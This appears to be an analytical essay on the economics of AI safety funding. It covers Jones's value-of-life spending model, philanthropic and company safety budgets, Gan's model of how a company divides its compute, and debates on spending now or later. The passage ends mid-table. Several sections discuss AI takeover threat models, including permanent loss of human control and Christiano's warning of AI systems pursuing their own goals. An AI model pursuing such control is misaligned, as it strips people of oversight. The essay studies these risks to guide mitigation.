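In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that American agencies use when they write safety rules, about $10 million for each life saved. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year, before any allowance for spending that doesn't work.

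Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their economic activity. He accepts that the comparison has many limits and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

His formula for the best level of spending is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk of extinction. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With a life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, V is about 180. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best share is about 1.8% of income.

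In practice η changes as spending rises, so Jones also specifies how the risk responds to spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending (x = 0) and falls to (1 − φ)δ₀ with unlimited spending, because only a fraction φ of it is removable. The constant α determines how quickly it falls. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and the danger comes in ten years. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He gives no weight to future generations.

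| Assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Some weight on future people, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

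Jones then ran the calculation 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

Jones's estimate of justified spending is large whether the danger is five years away or twenty, which seems to support the low-regret case. But Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by the same proportion in both cases. If research takes ten years to produce usable results, that assumption fails for the five-year case.

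### A problem with the baseline result

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the value-of-life figures behind it. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The discrepancy appears to come from how the March 2025 version of the model treats time. According to Jones, spending is worthwhile only if

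ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger, and W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. With the baseline values of 0.5, 10 and 0.6, the result is 3, well above 1. T appears in the formula because ten years of spending reduce the risk more than one year does. But the model compares that benefit with only one year's lost consumption, even though people bear the cost for all ten years. If the cost covers all ten years, T cancels out. The first dollar then returns about 40 cents under Jones's full formula, and the optimal spending in the baseline is zero. The same would probably be true in most of his random runs.

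Large spending is still worthwhile if the risk is higher. With the corrected cost and Jones's other baseline inputs, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. In the AI Impacts survey, which Jones cites, the median researcher put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though not specifically for the next ten years. Someone who accepts those figures can defend spending on the scale Jones recommends. To defend it at a risk of 1%, they would have to assume that spending is more effective than he does, or give weight to future generations.

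The effectiveness of safety spending matters as much as the size of the risk, but Jones has no data on it. He assumes a baseline ξ of 0.5 and varies it from 0 to 0.99 in the random runs. Nobody has measured how much spending a year's GDP, or even a billion dollars, would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.

A simpler calculation is more useful for the budgets that funders control. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $1 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by 3 in 10 million. Jones's baseline curve implies a reduction of only about 1 in 10 million per billion dollars, but that curve describes spending on the scale of a whole economy. The best billion dollars of research might reduce the risk by far more than that, or not at all.

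The asymmetry argument can support so many projects because nobody can show that a given project falls short of a threshold as low as 3 in 10 million. Comparing projects with each other is more informative than checking each one against the threshold. Jones notes that his method also works for asteroids and climate change, so a funder could apply it to pandemics too. If a billion dollars spent on pandemic prevention would lower the chance of extinction by 6 in 10 million, and the same amount spent on AI safety research would lower it by 4 in 10 million, both pass the test, but the funder should pay for pandemic prevention first. These estimates would be very rough, but the funder would at least have to make the same kind of guess for both.

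### How much people spend now

No authoritative total exists for AI safety spending. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects figures for several philanthropic funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The total on its website then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, Longview will direct about $350 million that year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

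Together these come to a little under $500 million for 2026. Some of that may go to other causes, and the sum leaves out governments, AI companies and Coefficient Giving, a major funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Adding the income of research organisations would count some of the money twice. FAR.AI, for example, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

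AI companies may spend as much on safety as philanthropists do. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power during one week of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of that year, and at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half went on something other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% was research, and the week was typical, Anthropic used about $240 million worth of computing power on safety in three months. The true figure could easily be much lower, because the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use. The 6% also depends on what Anthropic's staff counted as safety work, and they describe their labels as best-effort.

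Even a total of several billion dollars a year would be small by Jones's standards. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, roughly six hundred times the philanthropic funding planned for 2026. Private investors put a similar amount, $285.9 billion, into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

This gap means that current budgets are far below the level at which Jones's curve predicts strongly diminishing returns. It does not show that a funder should multiply spending by several hundred, because the field could not hire enough capable researchers to use the money, and Jones's higher figures depend on inputs that nobody has verified. Whether to add another $100 million depends mostly on what the next projects would achieve and what their staff would otherwise do.

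### What safety work displaces inside an AI company

Computing power, or compute, is often the scarce resource inside an AI company. Gan modeled how a company should divide it. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the output himself. The model covers the period between the Automated Coder milestone and AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, during which compute doubles every six months. Capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

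The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger builds up with each month that people use a system of a given capability, and part comes from each step to a more capable one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the learning in the baseline happens without any dedicated compute, for example from studying systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

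learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

In Gan's model, a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how late each advance can be. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, the regulator can raise safety research's share of compute to 14.8% by cutting customers' share from 45% to 35.2%. Customers lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value, because Gan assumes that they give up the least valuable uses first. Safety researchers get nearly three times as much compute but learn only 36% faster.

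| Policy (customers bear the cost) | Catastrophe risk if 75% is assumed at full speed | If 25% is assumed | If 5% is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stays at 5% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8% | 57.7% | 16.3% | 3.1% |
| Safety gets more at first, less later | 51.0% | 13.8% | 2.6% |

The best timetable gives safety research more than a third of all compute at the start and brings it back down to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early knowledge is worth more because it reduces all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because the company has less compute then and its models are weaker.

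None of these risks is an estimate. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range. In the same example, a careful regime lowers the risk to 40%. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, the best timetable would leave it at about 58% instead of 51%. The results therefore depend on safety research working about as well as the AI Futures Project supposed.

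### Who should give up the compute

The regulator could also take compute for safety research from capability research. This slows development, so safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but people are exposed to the systems at each level for longer. Starting from the constant 14.8% policy, moving a unit of compute to safety research from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than moving a unit from customers.

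However, slower research also delays the finished system, so customers wait longer for the compute that becomes available when capability research is complete. If they could use all of it immediately, each unit of service they gave up would yield 0.084 units of safety if the compute for safety came from their own share, but only 0.062 if it came from research. The compute should then come from customers' share. If they could use none of the freed compute, the delay would matter less and research would be the better source, at 0.111. In the baseline, the better source changes when customers' share after completion is about 63.5%.

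A larger safety budget also shifts the burden towards capability research. Customers give up their least valuable uses first, so each further cut hurts them more. Once the permitted loss of services is above about 30%, capability research should contribute even if customers could use all the freed compute. It should also contribute if it starts with more than 64% of the company's compute, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 73% figure that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. That conclusion is uncertain, as is the spending estimate, because the 73% includes free users and internal work.

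All of these answers depend on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, a rate that Gan chose without estimating it. If the value falls much faster than in the baseline, research should contribute at the 11.5% limit, however much of the freed compute customers can use later. If it falls more slowly, the whole contribution should come from customer service, even if customers could use none of the freed compute.

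### Choosing before knowing how safety research works

Gan also applied minimax regret to a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance. He considered 13 versions of how safety research might work. In some it is less productive, in others its results partly stop applying to stronger models, and in three it also advances capability. For each version, regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best constant shares for that version.

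If customers can use all the freed compute and the limit on lost services is 11.5%, the minimax-regret choice is 50% for capability research and 14.5% for safety. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, this choice has essentially no regret. Regret in those ten versions never exceeded 0.28 percentage points under the other limits and assumptions about freed compute that Gan tried. The regulator can therefore set the shares without knowing how productive safety research is.

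The largest regret, 5.9 percentage points, occurs when safety work also advances capability. Customers then get better models sooner, so they lose less from the same safety shares than the limit allows. A regulator who had known this would have set higher shares, up to that limit. In this model, learning whether safety research advances capability is more valuable than learning how well it works.

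Gan's test covers uncertainty about safety research but not about when AGI will arrive, because every version starts at the Automated Coder milestone and takes 18 months at full speed. It compares the chosen fixed shares only with others that stay within the same limit on lost services, so it can't show whether losing those services is worthwhile. For example, if safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, those shares still have no regret, even though they lower the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9% to 96.8% and customers lose about 11% of their services.

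## Should the money and work be spent now or later?

Gan's model supports early safety research, but it covers a period that lasts only 18 months at full speed. Over several decades, the case for working early is weaker because researchers may study problems that turn out not to matter, and unspent money earns a return.

### Ord on early and late work

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might then learn that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

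The other effects favour starting early. Course setting means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction, and an earlier correction saves more. Self-improvement means lasting gains in skill or organisation, such as a university degree, which people can use for longer if they get it earlier. Growth is work that produces more labour later, for example by raising money to invest or persuading other people to join. Serial depth matters when research has stages that must follow one another, because hiring more people near the end doesn't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about serial depth, since the business examples he knew suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

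He concluded that people should build general resources first and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics. A reader added that a movement needs real research to attract would-be researchers, who learn things from concrete work that planning can't teach them.

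This advice depended on AGI being far away. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, 26 years after his essay. He expected a movement to grow by a double-digit percentage each year until it had recruited the people who were easiest to reach. At 20% a year, one hour of recruiting would lead to about 114 hours after 26 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, which is 12 years away. At the same growth rate, one hour would lead to about 9 hours after 12 years and less than 2 after three years.

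Researchers can also foresee which work will be useful better than they could in 2014, because they can now experiment on systems that may be the direct ancestors of AGI. Both changes strengthen the case for direct research. Ord's original advice still fits quite well if AGI arrives late.

### How fast a fund should spend

Ord described these effects without calculating how much to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, attempted the calculation for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence. Research here includes safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is any means of affecting how developers build AGI, from personal contacts to laws.

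With their best guesses filled in, money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year as follows:

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The funder chooses x_R and x_I, the annual spending on research and influence. Unspent money grows at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns: doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research or 15% more influence. Research loses 3% of its value each year as AI changes. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, for example as companies that listen to the funder fall behind others. Influence also gets more expensive as competitors arrive, which the factor c represents, and eventually costs 50 times what it did in 2015.

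Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, and each can partly substitute for the other. The chance that AGI goes well, Q, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder tries to maximise

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the timeline, the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The last factor reduces the weight of later successes by about 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might happen first. Preparedness in 2035 therefore counts only to the extent that AGI is likely to arrive around then.

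Cook and Corlouer solved this for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium and 4% in the hard.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

*Approximate best spending per year, as a share of the fund, averaged over 2022–2030.*

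Earlier arrival raises the best spending rate at every level of difficulty, most of all in the hard case. In that case the funder starts on the flat lower part of the S-curve, where a little more preparedness barely changes the chance of success. With decades available, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part. With a median arrival date of 2030, there is no time to save, so the best rate is the highest in the table.

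Actual spending was much slower. Cook and Corlouer estimated that Coefficient Giving spent less than 3% of its AI risk money in 2021, and that the FTX Future Fund, another large donor, spent less than 2%. They compared their best schedules with spending a constant 4% a year, which was more than funders were spending. In the medium case, the best schedule raised U by 39% if the median was 2030, 15% if it was 2040 and 12% if it was 2050. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it raised U by less than 2%. Spending too slowly is therefore a serious mistake mainly when AGI comes early.

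### How far to trust these rates

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook wrote that he spent at least five minutes estimating each one, and sometimes no more. He based one of them, the 20% growth rate, on the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, which he put at $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion in 2022. The 2022 figure included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt within three weeks of publication. Without his fortune, the growth rate would be about 6% a year.

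This weakens the result but does not overturn it. When Cook and Corlouer also tried a growth rate of 5%, the best spending rate fell but stayed above what funders were spending. A smaller fund should also save more at first, because it is further from the steep part of the curve.

Cook and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness. Academics and companies produce safety research without this funder's money, and may produce a great deal over several decades. If they solve the problem, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters. The model also simplifies by assuming a single funder, while real donors watch each other, and one may cut its grants when another spends more.

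In November 2022 Cook also tested which schedules work across many different assumptions, drawing nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. Among plans that spend the same percentage every year, 4% to 6% did best. When the rate could change in 2030, the best plan spent about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary.

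These rates are lower than most of those in the table, partly because Cook let the funder keep some money for a last-minute effort once AGI was clearly close. He thought the best rates would probably be higher without that option. The schedules are robust in that they do well on average across his ranges, a test closer to expected value than to minimax regret. A funder who disagrees with his ranges could reach a different answer.

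### A model with lower rates

Michael Dickens built a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* and got lower rates. In the model, a group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and an unknown amount of research is needed to make it safe. Everyone dies if the donors haven't paid for enough research by then. Otherwise, the donors can spend their remaining money on other good things.

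If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate in this model peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the donors spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If it is only ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI has not arrived. In both models the best rate is higher when AGI is near, but for a median around 2030 it is 5% a year in this model and 25% to 35% in the other.

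The clearest reason for the gap is that the models value leftover money differently. Dickens's donors still want money after AGI arrives, and their benefit is the logarithm of what remains. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance that AGI goes well. In an earlier draft, Dickens also gave leftover money no value, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, in some conditions everything at once. He changed the model because people who can spend money on only one thing will obviously spend a lot on it.

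The right assumption depends on the donor. A foundation that could also fund global health has another use for its money, as Dickens assumes, but a fund that exists only to make AI safe does not. Dickens himself doubted whether money would keep its value, since AGI might change the economy so much that charitable capital became almost useless.

The models also differ on how money turns into research. In Dickens's model, donors can buy any amount of research at once at the same unit price, so they lose nothing by saving for years and then spending everything, unless AGI arrives first. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending ten years' budget in a single year produces only about twice as much research as spending one year's budget (10^0.3 is about 2), which is a strong reason to start early and spread the work out. Their funder also has to buy influence before it becomes expensive. Dickens's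 model leaves this out.

The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks from these figures. Dickens thought it more likely than not that funders concerned with the long-term future were spending too slowly. His lower rates are more useful as a warning to a general foundation against spending all its money in case AGI comes soon.

### The case for saving

The economist Robin Hanson goes further than Dickens, arguing that most safety work should wait. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later, when people could see how AI systems actually fail. Engineers have usually learned to control a technology by studying its details in use. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction.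 They would not have known where to begin, and he thought it equally foolish to build a research field long before anyone needed it.

Hanson would still keep a small group at work, perhaps 10 to 100 people, to watch for signs that the time had come. He also feared that decades of false alarms would make the public ignore a real one. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he allowed one main exception, a sudden takeoff in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. Society would then have no chance to learn from smaller failures. He considered such a takeoff unlikely because innovation usually consists of many small steps.

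In 2019 Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least another century, and his argument for waiting depends on a similarly long timeline. At a real return of 5%, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a hundred years but only $1.16 million in three. He thought a field should be built when the time needed to build it roughly matches the time until it is useful. If training researchers takes five years and AGI may arrive in two to thirty years, that condition is already met. He also wanted to wait until people could test working AI systems for concrete failures, which they can now do. His argument still counts against detailed work on machines that nobody can yet describe.

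A newer argument for saving starts from the opposite forecast, that AI will soon improve itself very quickly. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss what donors should do in that case. Investments might then grow 10 to 100 times. AI workers could replace scarce human staff, so organisations could expand more easily. Donors could direct AI researchers towards interpretability, computer security or defences against pandemics. They argue that most philanthropic money should therefore be spent during the intelligence explosion, not before it.

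According to Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She thinks 30% to 50% would be better. Spread evenly, that is roughly 9% to 15% a year, compared with 1.5% under MacAskill's suggestion. Manifund, which distributes donations and would benefit from earlier giving, published her reply on its website.

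She points out that many future donors already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor's $1 billion would be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, everyone else's AI shares will have too. In her example, the $10 billion then joins about $1 trillion a year of other donations, so the donor's share falls from 50% to 1%. This is a good objection if a donation does less when others give more, but it fails if the AI workers of that period can turn $1 trillion into useful work as easily as people now use $2 billion.

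Carol N also thinks that if people wait until AI can replace them completely before paying for it to solve alignment, they will already have given up control. Donors would be relying on AI systems to find out whether AI can be trusted. MacAskill worries that philanthropists may have to learn from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. He and Davidson also accept that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

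Part of the dispute is about what the money is for. Carol N explains that MacAskill expects the possible futures in which humanity survives to differ greatly, so he puts relatively more value on choosing among them. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe during the intelligence explosion has less reason to save, because saved money may arrive too late.

### Waiting for better tools

A funder can accept most of these objections and still delay some projects. Safety research often involves a lot of programming, and AI tools are making programming faster. A team that starts next year may need much less time than one that starts today.

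Suppose that a project would take 24 months with today's tools, that research speed doubles every year, and that a team is stuck with the tools it has when it starts. If the team waits d months, it finishes after

d + 24 × 2^(−d/12) months

The best delay is about 5.7 months. The work then takes 17.3 months, so the team finishes after 23 months, only one month earlier than if it started immediately. But it uses 28% less labour, and its members can do something else while they wait.

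Waiting makes a project finish sooner only if each month of delay saves more than a month of work. At this rate of tool improvement, that is true only for projects that would take more than 12/ln 2 months (about 17.3) if started now. Shorter projects finish soonest if they start immediately.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a team can't change its tools. A team that starts today and adopts each improvement as it appears finishes the 24-month project in about 15 months. Waiting 5.7 months would delay the finish to nearly 18 months from today, but would still save about a fifth of the labour. Some experiments commit a team to one model or method throughout, but programmers can usually switch coding assistants halfway through a project.

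The 2026 estimates of how much AI speeds up programming vary too widely to determine how long to wait. If Kokotajlo's central estimate (a factor of 2 in August 2026, rising quickly) applied to the whole 24-month project and the team still could not upgrade, the team would do best to wait nearly 11 months. It would then finish after 19.6 months and use 63% less labour. But at his lower bound of 1.04, any delay makes the team finish later.

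Few projects consist entirely of programming. Researchers also have to choose a question, collect data from people, wait for experiments to run and decide whether a result means what it appears to mean. Even with Kokotajlo's central estimate, waiting to start a project makes it finish sooner only if programming takes up more than about 60% of the original 24 months. A large software tool for testing models might meet that threshold, but a study that follows people's use of AI for two years would not.

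The case for saving money to spend on automated safety research later depends on which tasks AI systems can do. If they could choose good questions and judge their own results, a funder would have much more reason to save. If they mostly write code and run experiments, they will produce more results for people to check, and experienced researchers will become more valuable. A funder preparing for either possibility could pay now to develop reliable ways to check AI-generated research, because these must exist before anyone can safely use the extra output.

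A team with several possible projects can start with those that better tools will not speed up much and leave the programming for later. This does little harm if AGI arrives late, but a funder who expects it early should be careful about delaying work. When a result has to reach an AI company before its next major model, waiting for better tools could save labour but make the team miss the deadline.

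### What money cannot buy quickly

Cook and Corlouer's second model separates capacity that grows, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work, which loses half its value in about 17 months. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan uses 5% to 10% of the field's capacity each year on direct work. With a median of 2040 or 2050, the share is at most about 3% for now, and the rest keeps growing. This is close to Ord's original advice, but the model assumes that capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%.

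Dickens got an even stronger result when he tried treating labour the same way as money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruitment and training returned 20% a year, and that the median AGI date was 2050. The model's best plan was to do no direct research until 2050. By then there would be a 50% chance that AGI had already arrived, with no new research done to make it safe. Dickens was not sure he had modelled labour correctly. A funder who wanted acceptable results if AGI arrived early would have to reject this plan, however well it did on average.

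Recruitment and training also need some ongoing direct research. Students learn by working on real problems with experienced researchers, so if few such researchers are available, more scholarships will not quickly produce many more graduates. New organisations take time too. Carol N notes that their staff have to work out what to do, learn to trust each other and earn the confidence of outsiders. Grantmakers need practice, and they can only find out later which grants worked. A government testing team also takes time to build because it has to hire people with rare skills and persuade companies to give it access to their models.

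Much of the spending that MacAskill would support before the intelligence explosion lets donors give more, and more effectively, when AI is advancing fastest. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already do this, since they help organisations get started and show donors what works. If she is right, saving 95% of the money would leave donors with much more money but too few organisations able to use it.

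Anton Leicht, in *The Flood* (2026), expects employees of leading AI companies to become very rich as their companies go public, which could happen soon. Many of these employees care about safety. Leicht is mainly concerned with political donations in the United States, where only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to take the money. He thinks these groups share much the same strategy, so donors who fund them will be making one large bet. If the spending looks too narrow and conspicuous, it could provoke a backlash that makes politicians avoid AI safety altogether.

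Leicht's example is a draft federal bill that would have strengthened rules for advanced AI in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups opposed it, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor. Leicht liked the draft, so his criticism is partly a disagreement about policy, and he accepts that the groups had reasons to oppose it. But a donor who supported the bill would have had almost nobody to fund. MacAskill and Davidson raise a related danger, that too much money could attract people who only want a share of it.

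Donors who expect to give much more in two years could pay now to train grant assessors, and make small grants to several new groups with different approaches. They could then give the larger donations to the groups that had done well. Some of the new groups would fail, but the donors would find out while the grants were still small.

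## Should planning concentrate on early arrival?

A funder who has settled how much to spend this year still has to choose which AGI arrival dates to prepare for. The expected value of a project depends on both the probability of the scenario it prepares for and its leverage, the good it does if that scenario comes true. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving later. A project that would do 10 units of good if AGI arrived early has an expected value of 2 units, while a project that would do 2 units of good if it arrived later has an expected value of 1.6. The funder should choose the first project, even though it probably prepares for the wrong date.

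### The case for early arrival

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney points out that people who work on AI safety have argued a great deal about the probabilities of different timelines and much less about leverage. He thinks each person has more influence if AGI comes soon, because few others will have had the chance to work on safety by then. It is also easier to plan now for AGI that arrives soon than for AGI that arrives after a long slump and a change of technology.

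Switching from early-arrival work to later-arrival work is also easier than the reverse. A funder who prepares for 2028 has time to make a new plan if AI arrives later, but a funder who prepares for 2045 does not have that time if AI arrives in 2028. Delaney makes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes years and can't be rushed.

Most of the danger may come from early arrival. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a 70% chance of arriving later, with a 2% risk. Early arrival then accounts for 6 of the 7.4 percentage points of total risk, or about 80%. Delaney calls concentrating on early arrival for this reason "firefighting", and it suits people who think the overall risk is fairly low.

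Someone who thinks the risk is very high may instead conclude that planning should concentrate on later arrival. Suppose the chance q that AGI goes well rises with the amount of work along an S-shaped logistic curve. A little extra work then raises q in proportion to q(1 − q). In the example, q is 80% for early arrival and 98% for later arrival, so the same work helps about eight times as much in the early case. But if q were 2% for early arrival and 50% for later arrival, it would help about thirteen times as much in the later case. Delaney calls this reasoning "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for assuming that the cards you need will come.

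Delaney has other reasons for considering later dates. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years, and a future US administration may be more willing to regulate AI. On balance he leans towards early arrival and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of the forecast, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On that forecast, Delaney's rule would mean planning for about 2028 or 2029 instead of the median, 2034.

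### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made the most prominent recent case for urgency in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI by the fastest and easiest route. He expects them to go more slowly, so he hopes the chance is much lower, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high. He has no quantitative model and says that any number is someone's subjective opinion.

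His main reason is that AI may soon automate AI research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He also cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did less than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

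Christiano long expected AI to develop fairly gradually (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026), but he has changed his mind quickly. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year. By November he thought it was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). A warning from someone with a record of moderate views deserves more attention than one from a habitual pessimist, but it is still one person's judgement. The writer Ramez Naam disagrees with forecasts of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing.

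Even if Christiano is right about the danger, a funder has to ask whether more safety work would reduce it. His lectures mostly provide evidence about probability and risk, and they do little to support Delaney's claim that early arrival is easier to plan for. Christiano complains that AI companies hold the most important information. Three METR researchers spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic, and outsiders have to rely on their conclusions. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until their security and governance are good enough to let them stop later. If they did, AGI would arrive later, and some of the slower safety projects would have time to finish.

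### How much the future is worth on each date

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question the case for concentrating on early arrival in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They consider three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without people: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This milestone differs from AGI, but the dates match early, middle and late arrival fairly well.

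In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds human-level AI first, and progress then becomes extremely fast. Governments have barely adopted AI, and safety funders have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well. By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI, but other companies may have overtaken today's leaders and China may be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower by then, which could give people longer to use human-level AI workers while they can still control them.

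Taylor and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product:

chance of avoiding AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

A project can raise either term, but its value depends on both. Lowering the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point matters more if the future without a takeover is a good one. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power matters only if AI systems do not take over themselves.

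Each of them compared the second term across the three dates by estimating four probabilities and multiplying them. Each probability in the table is conditional on success in the rows above it, and the last row gives the products.

| Chance of success (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
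| The world avoids other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
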